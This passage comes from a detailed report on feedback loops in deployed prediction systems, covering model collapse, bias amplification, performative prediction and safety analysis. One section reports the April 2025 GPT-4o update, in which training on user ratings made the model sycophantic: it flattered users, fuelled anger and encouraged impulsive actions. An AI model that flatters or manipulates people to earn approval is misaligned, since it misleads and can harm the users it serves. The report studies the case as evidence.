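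The share of real text in each round can shrink towards zero if it doesn't shrink too fast. Hardt proves that the model converges on real text exactly when the shares from all the rounds add up to infinity, or when one round uses only real text. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite, and a tenth of the original error is left after nine rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite, and the error levels off at half its original size.

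Keeping old generated text makes convergence much slower. A model trained on the whole pool already matches it, so adding the model's output leaves the pool's distribution unchanged, and only new real text moves the next model. As the pool grows, each round's new real text makes up a smaller share of it. If every round adds constant amounts of real and generated text, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−r), where r is the fraction of each round's added text that is real.

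| Real share of each round's new text | Rounds to remove nine tenths of the error, latest generated text only | Same, keeping all old text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | about 100 |
| 10% | 22 | about 10 billion |

Keeping old data therefore protects the die against losing a face by chance in one example, but preserves early models' mistakes in the other. Convergence fails altogether if the generated text doubles every round while real text arrives at a constant rate, because real text's share of the pool, summed over all rounds, is then finite.

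Hardt's result assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the sampling error that makes the die collapse. Under that assumption, a model trained only on its predecessor's text would reproduce the predecessor perfectly. The result also requires every context to keep appearing in the training data, and it treats real text as a fixed source. If people begin to write like the models they read, some of the text counted as real will also reflect the models' influence.

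### How great a risk for leading models?

Recent papers agree more on the mechanism of collapse than on how much it matters in practice. Xie and Hu call collapse a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse generated data, and inevitable when they use nothing else. They say even a small proportion of generated data can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. The claim about recovery holds for a die with no fresh rolls, but in Hardt's model a steady supply of real text repairs the damage.

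Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, are more cautious. They write that researchers still debate how far the effect goes and whether it is inevitable, but that the evidence suggests models slowly get worse without enough high-quality data. They say developers have responded with data cleaning, watermarks that make generated text recognizable later, policies on synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance".

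*Dream machine* describes the evidence of collapse in recent model releases as mixed as of mid-2026, and notes that companies have mostly not disclosed how much generated text they filter out. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model is healthy because the loop is weak or because its developer filtered well. It seems fair to treat collapse as a real danger that developers have to manage, but one for which nobody has published clear evidence in a leading model.

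Filtering also has limits. Racca and colleagues study a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals valid sentences one at a time. The player must eventually produce only valid sentences that have not yet appeared. In their version, the opponent may also replay the player's earlier sentences, including invalid ones.

A player can defend against replay by ignoring any sentence it has already produced, but this filter also discards real evidence when the opponent reveals a valid sentence that the player has already guessed. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection, a careful player can get around this without extra examples. If the number may differ from one language to another, replay can make an otherwise winnable game unwinnable for some infinite collections. Unlike the web, the opponent in this game is as unhelpful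 as possible, so the result shows that filtering can fail but not how often it does.

### Bias when models label the data

A model can also become more one-sided over successive rounds while its output remains fluent. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of women who work in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The most accurate model therefore labels every picture "nurse". If people post as many model-labelled pictures as there were originally, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that labelled a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" would be less accurate but would keep the share at 67 per cent.

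Taori and Hashimoto call a training method faithful if the bias of a model's output is close to the bias of its training data. Let δ be the largest difference between the two, and let b be the share of new data that models label. The first model can be off by δ. A fraction b of that error enters the new data, and the next model can add another δ of its own. In the long run, the total is at most

δ + bδ + b²δ + … = δ/(1 − b).

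The total is at most 2δ if models label half the new data and at most 5δ if they label 80 per cent. The share b acts as a feedback coefficient and is below 1 as long as people label some of the data.

They tested this on pictures of activities that the dataset associated more with women, such as cooking. The people were female in 70 per cent of these pictures, but the first model labelled them female in 90 per cent. After 16 rounds in which models labelled 80 per cent of the new data, the figure was 97 per cent. Most of the distortion came from the first round of ordinary training, before any feedback. For activities associated with men, the models labelled more people male over time. On a different task, recognizing dogs among other objects, δ was small, and 90 rounds raised the share of pictures labelled "dog" by only 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy improved over the same rounds because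 the dataset was growing, so a developer would have reason to keep retraining.

The effect of retraining a language model on generated text depends heavily on how the model chooses each word. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small early model, on a mixture in which 80 per cent of the new text was generated. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, tends to produce repetitive text. Their measure of this repetition, the number of stray quotation marks per passage, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. It rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model drew words at random from among the likelier ones. In the human text, 23 per cent of passages were toxic. The share in the models' output stayed at 14.5 per cent with random draws and fell to 11.5 per cent with beam search. The first models were already less toxic than their data, and beam search widened that difference,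 so a feedback loop can also amplify a bias that most people would welcome.

### Bias when the audience also changes

In those experiments, the mix of pictures and prompts stays the same. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of feedback, in which people a model serves badly use it less and so supply fewer prompts for its successor. The paper distinguishes preference bias, a lean towards one group's content, from disparate bias, a difference in how well the model performs for two groups.

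To measure preference bias, they had models continue news articles, half from left-leaning outlets and half from right-leaning ones, and counted the continuations that a classifier judged to be right-leaning. A neutral model would score about 50 per cent. Over three rounds, the researchers reduced the left-leaning share of the prompts from 40 to 22 per cent to imitate departing users. Each model trained on its predecessor's continuations. (The paper is inconsistent about which side supplied more of the original articles.)

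| Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters | Right-leaning at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each round continues training the last model, on generated text | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Same, on real text | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Each round starts again from the original model, on generated text | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Same, on real text | 55.9% | 60.9% |

In the real-text rows, shifting the prompts without any generated text has a small effect. Most of the increase comes from the generated text, and that increase grows larger when each model inherits its predecessor's parameters as well as its output.

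Another of their tests casts doubt on whether losing users makes the lean worse. With an older model, Llama 2, the score rose from 58.0 to 74.0 per cent when the left-leaning share of the prompts shrank, and to 74.6 per cent when that share stayed the same but the prompts were new each round. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on generated text can amplify a lean, but much weaker evidence that the loss of users adds to the effect. The researchers also set the group shares themselves, so they didn't test whether real users would leave.

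Wang and colleagues measured disparate bias as the gap in accuracy between easy school maths problems and hard olympiad problems. This gap narrowed, but overall accuracy also dropped. For example, if a model went from solving 80 per cent of the easy problems and 40 per cent of the hard ones to solving 50 and 30 per cent, the gap would halve even though the model had become less accurate on both.

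Keeping the earlier data slowed the rise in preference bias on the news task but didn't reverse it. Wang and colleagues had more success when they generated several continuations for each prompt and kept those that stayed close in content to the real article, with extra samples for the disadvantaged group. Bias also didn't increase in their preliminary test of direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, in this case the more coherent one. The score went from 63.1 to 61.3 per cent, so the result of the loop depends on the training method as well as the data.

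### Fairness collapse

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about differences between groups. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on them and repeated this for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of real biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

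The researchers then asked each model to pick a person's profession from two options. Their main measure, the equal-opportunity gap, compares how often the model correctly identifies the profession of men and women who do the same job. If it is right for 90 per cent of female nurses and 70 per cent of male nurses, the difference for nurses is 20 points. The overall gap averages the squares of these differences, so a higher number means less equal treatment. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

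| Round | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, because the fairness gap widened while the MMLU score barely changed. The later rounds support it less clearly. With continued biographies, the gap stayed level from the first round to the third while MMLU fell by more than six points. With whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting value as the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing.

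They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the first version. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which, like the biased coin, had become easier to predict because of the model's influence. The improvement therefore does not show that the model got better at predicting human writing.

The two studies may be compatible, because a gap between groups can widen while a model is still competent but relies increasingly on stereotypes, then narrow when the model starts to fail for everyone. The whole-biography results follow this pattern, and the maths results resemble its second half. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies used different tasks and models. Still, a shrinking gap is an improvement only if accuracy has held up for both groups.

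### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users influence the next model more directly through ratings. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The clearest public case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

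The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings, which sometimes favour more agreeable answers, probably increased the sycophancy.

The checks before release also relied partly on user approval. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. If user ratings help to train a model and user approval helps to decide its release, an error in what users reward can pass both stages. A company that chooses a recommender system by how much people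 use it takes a similar risk.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, not whether the advice later turned out well.

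OpenAI's sycophantic update is good evidence for one step of the loop, that training on user ratings can make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about repeated retraining, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, apparently before ratings of the sycophantic model could be used to train a successor. Nobody knows whether users who had grown used to praise would have rated a more honest model lower, making the feedback self-fulfilling, or would have tired of the flattery. OpenAI also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

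### Failure when everyone wants the same thing

In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues found that retraining can fail even when ratings reflect what users really need. In their mathematical model, the users and the AI have the same goal. But users adapt their prompts to the AI they have, a prompt only partly reveals what its author wants, and the developer retrains greedily, always deploying whatever looks best on the data so far.

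Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of a system's users want a summary of a document and 40 per cent want a detailed analysis, but all of them type "explain this". The best single response is a summary, which satisfies 60 per cent. The others could add the word "detailed", but it has no effect on the current model's response, so they don't bother. Because nobody uses the word, retraining never teaches the model what it means. The users who want an analysis keep getting summaries, although they would be better off if they typed the word and the model responded to it.

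Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in every problem their model covers, retraining has some chance of settling on a worse outcome than the best available one because it explores too little, though that chance could be small in a particular case. They also find a range of problems in which the system ends up worse than it began. In the example, this could happen if the model at first gave longer answers when users typed "detailed", but an unlucky early batch of records made those answers look unwanted. The retrained model would stop giving longer answers, users would stop typing the word, and satisfaction would fall to 60 per cent.

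To fix this problem, the developer would have to try responses that do not look best from its records, just as a police force would have to patrol some places at random. Users would also have to experiment, because the developer can learn what "detailed" means only if someone types the word. Better ratings would not help, since the users in the example already report honestly whether they got what they wanted.

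## How to detect a feedback loop and measure its strength

In most of the simulations so far, the researchers programmed the feedback themselves, so they knew how strong it was. A company with a live model has to estimate the strength from data, and its ordinary records are rarely enough.

### Why logs rarely settle the question

Suppose a forecaster deploys the biased coin's model with a slope of 0.25, and the tosses show a true slope of 0.25. A stable signal of 0.2 and a feedback coefficient b of 0.2 would produce this result, because 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. A stable signal of 0.25 with no feedback would produce it too. With more tosses under the same model, the forecaster could measure the slope more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is correct.

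Deploying a second model with a different slope would separate them, provided nothing else changed. But a company usually replaces its model for everyone at once, while other things are changing too. If a bank's defaults rise from 10 to 12 per cent after a new model raises interest rates, a recession that began in the same month could explain the whole increase. The video site's method of calculating b from two retrainings fails for the same reason.

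Comparing people who received high and low predictions from the same model may not isolate the effect of the predictions, because the model calculates each prediction from a person's features, and those features may affect the outcome directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe when a company can still estimate this effect from its logs. The company must have recorded every prediction, and the predictions must have been partly random, taken only a few distinct values, or depended on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome directly does. These guarantees no longer hold if the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of the features.

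### Tests on a stream of data

A drift detector is a program that raises an alarm when new data differ from earlier data. It requires only the data stream, but it doesn't show whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests two standard detectors on simulated feedback. One, which monitors the features, detected all but the weakest feedback when used with a simple threshold model. The other, which monitors the model's error rate, never detected any, because feedback can lower that rate.

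CheckerBoard is a proposed test meant to respond only to drift the model causes. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. With loan applications, for example, it might approve everyone with an income below the midpoint and refuse everyone above it, swapping the two rules every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, low incomes should become more common in the first period and high incomes in the second. A recession could also change who applies, but its effect would be unlikely to reverse every 1,000 applications.

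The test compares the first 100 and last 100 cases of each period to see whether the cases the pattern classified correctly have become more or less common than those it got wrong. A rank test then checks whether the difference is consistent across periods.

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Each case came from one of many sources, and a source's weight determined how often it supplied a case. The weights started between 0 and 1, and each prediction that triggered the feedback changed one weight by a fixed amount.

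| Change in weight per triggering prediction | Runs with an alarm, self-negating feedback | Runs with an alarm, self-fulfilling feedback in one class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The test detects strong feedback well, but it can't distinguish the weakest feedback from none. A single alarm is also weak evidence of feedback. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent across the experiments by Gower-Winter and colleagues, who consider this low, but they set the rank test's threshold at 1 per cent, so a rate of 10 per cent is much higher than it should be.

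Outside changes interfered little with the test unless they came more often than the swaps. The test also worked on real loan and drinking-water records to which the researchers had added artificial feedback. It failed completely on credit-card records in which only 0.17 per cent of transactions were fraudulent. The researchers knew of no real data stream with confirmed feedback to try it on.

The test works best before the loop settles. When a threshold model that created its own feedback handled a quarter of the cases, detection became noticeably worse because the data soon stopped changing. The test detects changes that build up within a period, so it would probably miss an immediate effect, such as a higher interest rate that makes the same borrower default. A lender that used the test would also have to approve and refuse people by a rule it knew to be wrong.

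### Staggered and randomized deployment

A company can measure its model's effect without making deliberate errors by introducing the model in some places before others. Suppose a bank deploys a new model in ten branches in January and in ten similar branches in July. By June, defaults have risen from 10 to 13 per cent in the first group and from 10 to 11 per cent in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, the model added two percentage points and outside causes added one. Choosing the branches at random makes this assumption more credible. A hospital's hold-out set provides the same kind of comparison.

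This comparison gives the total effect of one model. To measure b, the company can add small random changes to individual predictions before acting on them. Suppose the video site randomly raises some predicted watch times by half a minute and lowers others by the same amount. If visitors then watch the first group of videos for three minutes longer on average than the second, b is 3.

Smaller changes disturb users less but require more data. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, measuring b with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 20,000 views in each group when the changes are half a minute, and two million when they are three seconds.

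The two groups must also not affect each other. If promoting one video pushes another down the page, the experiment overstates what would happen if all the predictions rose together. If one model learns from both groups, the changes also affect the comparison group. The experiment must last long enough to capture effects that carry over from one round to the next, as with the audience whose apparent b of 0.6 eventually built up to 1.5.

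### Performative power

A regulator may want to measure a platform's influence without access to its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power* (2022), propose a measure for this purpose. Performative power is the most a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. More precisely, it is

the maximum, over the permitted changes f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

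Here z(u) is a user's data under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is what that data would be after change f, and dist is a chosen measure of the distance between them. E is the average over random outcomes. If a change makes half the users watch 10 minutes more and half watch 10 minutes less, total viewing stays the same but the average distance is 10 minutes. A change in the overall average is therefore only a lower bound on performative power.

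Performative power depends on which changes and outcomes the investigator considers. It also differs from b, which measures the effect of each unit of change. A site with a b of 0.2 that can alter its predictions by 20 minutes can shift watch times by four minutes, which is more than the three minutes possible for a site with a b of 3 that can alter its predictions by only one minute.

A company with no performative power can learn but cannot steer, in the sense of the coin example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, under suitable conditions, the most a company can gain by steering is proportional to its performative power. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and two competitors with interchangeable services have none. This fits the intuition that a traffic forecast affects the roads less when drivers split their attention among several services.

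### An experiment on web search

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The case depended partly on how much a result's position affects its clicks. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect without Google's cooperation, using a Chrome extension.

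Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and chose an arrangement at random. It might leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

The researchers collected 56,971 clicks from 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024, and kept 45,625 after cleaning the data. Almost 99 per cent were on Google. Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 44 per cent. It lost more than half its clicks when it moved down two places. The second result lost 39 per cent of its clicks when it moved to third.

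The loss was larger when the page also had other items above or beside the results. On searches with a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent, compared with a page without any of these. This figure is less certain because such searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the data, or roughly 1,500 clicks spread over several arrangements.

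Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by raw clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it already had, like the video site with one top slot. Google's order seemed to reflect relevance, since its usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results got when the extension put them first.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate how much of a competitor's traffic Google could redirect. Suppose a shopping site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive when it ranks first or second. If rearranging the search results reduces those clicks by about 53 per cent, Google can redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

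The randomization makes this strong evidence that position affected these participants' clicks. The researchers recruited them personally or by email, so they may not represent search users in general. The experiment also relies on the assumption that a rearranged page doesn't affect a person's later searches. If Google permanently showed worse results first, users might learn to look further down or switch to another search engine. The extension never changed Google's algorithm, so the experiment doesn't measure how clicks affect later rankings.

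### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Rankings have a strong effect partly because a search engine controls the page, while other predictions have an effect only if someone reads them and acts. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted which pupils were unlikely to finish high school on time, so that schools could help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system's predictions for about 215,000 pupils in their last year before high school.

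The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 per cent of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

If the warnings had worked, they should have been self-negating. The researchers tested this by comparing pupils just above and just below each cut-off between labels. The same method can estimate a treatment's effect at a hospital's threshold.

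| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

These results don't rule out an effect from the warnings. The data are consistent with a large gain of 4.8 points, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but also with no gain. The comparison would also miss any benefit from counsellors who used the scores instead of the labels, because their help would not change suddenly at the cut-offs.

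There are reasons to expect a weak effect. About two thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and kept no systematic record of the help pupils received. If two thirds of schools look at a warning, half of those provide help, and help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by nine percentage points, then a warning raises that chance by only three points on average.

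Randomized trials of similar systems elsewhere also found limited effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in which about half of 73 schools received a warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower, but suspensions and low grade averages had not changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

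Perdomo and colleagues also found that characteristics of schools and districts would have been enough to choose which pupils to help. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions based on whole schools or districts would be equally reliable and easier to act on.

The study is good evidence that not every deployed prediction is strongly performative. About 11 per cent of pupils received the high-risk label each year. Even if the label raised their graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, the state's overall rate would rise by only about half a point. The change would also show up slowly in retrained models, because the model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who had reached the same grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and the scores began only in 2013–14. Weak feedback makes a model easier to maintain, but here it would also mean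 that the warnings were not helping the pupils they identified.

### What prediction intervals cost

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true outcome a stated share of the time, such as 90 per cent. Conformal prediction can construct one for almost any model. It sets aside some cases, measures how far the model's predictions missed on them, and makes the interval wide enough to cover 90 per cent of those misses. This works if new cases come from the same distribution as the set-aside cases, but deploying the model can change that distribution.

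Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study what is needed to construct intervals that will be valid once retraining has settled. They measure feedback as the most that the probability of any event can change when the predictor changes by one unit. For a yes-or-no outcome that has probability μ + bθ when the forecaster announces θ, this measure equals |b|.

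The stable forecast is then μ/(1 − b), so an error of one percentage point in μ becomes two points if b is 0.5 and ten points if b is 0.9. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, keeping the final error fixed takes 1/(1 − b)² times as many records as without feedback, or 4 times as many at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can avoid needing these extra records in the worst case, where the feedback is self-fulfilling. If b is −0.5, the error instead shrinks by a third.

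In their simulations, the number of records needed rose roughly as predicted. Their fitted line gives about 200 records without feedback and 1,300 when b is 0.7. That is about a sixfold increase, rather than the elevenfold increase the formula gives, because some of the records were needed regardless of feedback.

When the sensitivity is 1 or more, they prove that no number of records can guarantee intervals that are both valid at the stable model and informative. Suppose b is 1, and the true probability is either always 0.1 percentage points above the forecast or always 0.1 below it. A thousand records measure a probability near 50 per cent only to within about three percentage points, so they can't show whether it is above or below the forecast. Yet retraining would eventually take the forecast close to 100 per cent in the first case and close to zero in the second. More records would reveal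 a difference of this size, but any number of records would miss a small enough difference.

This result matters less in practice because the company needs valid intervals long before the forecast reaches its limit, which in this example would take about 500 retrainings starting from 50 per cent. However strong the feedback is, the company can get valid intervals by setting aside fresh cases after each deployment, as long as the model stays in place and the data then stop changing. In a test that combined real credit records with simulated responses from applicants, the coverage of intervals based on old data fell well below 90 per cent as feedback grew stronger. Intervals from a retrained model with fresh cases kept coverage near 90 per cent but were much wider.

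Feedback also affects how uncertain the model's parameters are. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals that include the sampling errors of all earlier rounds. In the coin's formula, each round carries over b times the previous round's error, so the variance eventually grows to 1/(1 − b²) times that of a single round. If b is 0.9, an interval based on the latest round alone is less than half as wide as it should be.

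### A procedure for deployers

These methods suggest a procedure for a company or public body that is about to deploy a model.

1. Record every prediction, the model version that made it, what staff or software did in response, and the outcome.
2. Introduce the model in randomly chosen places first, and compare them with the others for long enough to see delayed effects.
3. Where mistakes are cheap, add small random changes to some predictions and estimate b from the results, separately for groups that may respond differently. Where mistakes are costly, compare people on either side of an existing cut-off.
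4. Compare the whole confidence interval for b with the limit for retraining, which in the video site's formula is 1 without a penalty and 1 + δ with one. If the interval reaches the limit, reduce the influence of predictions on decisions or increase the penalty before automating retraining.
5. After each retraining, recalculate prediction intervals from fresh cases, and keep some of the randomization in place, because b can change.

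The fourth step requires a precise estimate. If the confidence interval for b runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the company might need from 4 to 100 times as much data for its prediction intervals at the stable model. A statistically insignificant result also does not prove safety. Wisconsin's interval, for example, included both no effect and a gain of more than 11 points.

Small random changes also can't show how people would respond to a very different model, so the procedure can't establish that a model is performatively optimal. A trial in a few places may miss effects that appear only when everyone uses the model, such as all drivers switching to the same road. And b measures how strongly predictions affect outcomes, not whether those effects are good. A hospital that withholds treatment from patients with a poor outlook could measure b accurately, confirm that retraining will settle, and still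 harm those patients.

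## Safety analyses that assume a fixed environment

Before a system is widely used, safety engineers have to estimate how often it will cause harm. They usually combine how often the system fails with how often its surroundings present a danger. Estimates of the danger normally come from past records, and most analyses treat the surroundings as exogenous, meaning that their behaviour does not depend on the system. This assumption is reasonable for a lightning rod, which does not make storms more frequent, but less so for a warning device, because people may take more risks once they trust it.

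### Event rates, operating conditions and control diagrams

A hypothetical warehouse fits its forklifts with a system that warns drivers when someone is about to step into their path. Drivers meet 10 such situations per 1,000 hours of driving. The system misses 1 per cent of them, and every miss leads to an accident.

An analyst can estimate the accident rate with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works down through the events that could cause it. Here an accident requires both a dangerous situation and a miss, so the analyst multiplies the number of dangerous situations by the chance of a miss. Ten dangerous situations per 1,000 hours and a 1 per cent chance of a miss give 0.1 accidents per 1,000 hours. This is correct only if the number of dangerous situations stays at 10 once the system is in use. Nothing in the tree connects the two figures, so an engineer who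 halves the miss rate will expect half as many accidents.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It normally includes operating conditions, such as trucks travelling below 10 kilometres an hour. But drivers who trust the system's warnings may start to break that limit. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes a more flexible kind of safety case for systems that adjust themselves while running. Before each adjustment, the system checks that the conditions for it hold. This check catches conditions that have already failed, but it could miss ones that will fail because of the adjustment. For example, a new warning setting might be safe at current speeds but lead drivers to go faster.

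Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of the commands each controller sends to what it controls and the feedback it gets back. Next they look for unsafe commands, such as a warning that comes late or never comes, and work out how each could arise. One common cause is an error in the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls. Drivers are controllers too, and a driver who believes the warning system never misses has such an error.

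STPA needs no event rates. According to Diemert and Weber, it defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident under a particular set of worst-case conditions. Analysts therefore try to prevent that state however often those conditions occur. They can still assume a fixed environment when they draw the system's boundary. According to *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), the boundary encloses the parts that designers, developers or automated agents can control to some degree. For a company repairing a roof, it includes that roof but not the neighbour's. If the warehouse's analysts leave drivers' habits outside the boundary, they will treat those habits as fixed.

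### Users who grow bolder

Suppose that drivers take more risks as the warnings keep them out of trouble. Let E be the number of dangerous situations in a period of 1,000 hours, and let each one lead to b more in the next period:

E_next = 10 + bE.

If b is below 1, E settles at 10/(1 − b). The miss rate stays at 1 per cent throughout.

| b | Dangerous situations in the first three periods | Settled number | Settled accidents per 1,000 hours |
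|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30 | none | none |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1 | none | none |

The fault tree's figure of 0.1 is right only in the first row. A b of 0.5 doubles the accident rate and a b of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. When b is 1 or more, there is no steady rate to certify. As on the video site, the growth would have to stop at some level in practice, but the formula does not give that level.

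The system may still be worth having. If the warehouse had 2 accidents per 1,000 hours before it installed the warnings, the system would still halve that rate at a b of 0.9, and the benefit would disappear only when b reached 0.95. But a regulator who approved the system expecting 0.1 accidents per 1,000 hours would see ten times as many at a b of 0.9.

A short trial could easily miss the problem. With b at 0.9, the expected number of accidents over the first three periods is 0.56, so there is a 57 per cent chance of seeing none. Without feedback, that chance would be 74 per cent. Counting dangerous situations is much more informative, because the trial would record about 56 with feedback and 30 without it.

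### When retraining changes the miss rate

The company could try to compensate by improving the model. Suppose b is 0.5, so the warehouse has 0.2 accidents per 1,000 hours, and retraining halves the miss rate to 0.5 per cent. If the drivers don't change, accidents fall to 0.1. If they come to trust the better system more and b rises to 0.8, dangerous situations increase from 20 to 50. Accidents then rise to 0.25, even though the model does better on every test of its accuracy.

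Retraining can also make the model worse. When a warned driver brakes in time, no accident follows, and the company's records may count the warning as a false alarm. A model trained on those records will warn less often, just as the hospital model's successful alerts removed the evidence that they were needed. If the miss rate rises to 3 per cent and b stays at 0.5, there will be 0.6 accidents, six times the certified figure. The extra accidents may then make drivers more careful. If b falls to 0.2 as a result, the rate drops to about 0.38.

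The two loops can also strengthen each other. Fewer warnings might make the warehouse seem safer, so drivers take more risks. More risks produce more warnings that drivers heed, and retraining treats those as false alarms. Suppose the number of dangerous situations and the miss rate are both 10 per cent above the levels at which they would settle. On its own, each excess would halve every period. But if each also adds 60 per cent of its size to the other every period, both excesses rise to 11 per cent (5 + 6), then to 12.1 per cent, and keep growing. An analyst who measured each loop separately would find a coefficient of 0.5 both times and wrongly conclude that the system will settle.

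Accidents increase because drivers respond to the warnings and the company retrains on the resulting records. This doesn't require the model to have goals. The warning model only classifies situations, and in the first version of the example it doesn't learn. Engineers could therefore prove that the model has no goals and still certify the wrong accident rate.

### What adaptive control assumes about the plant

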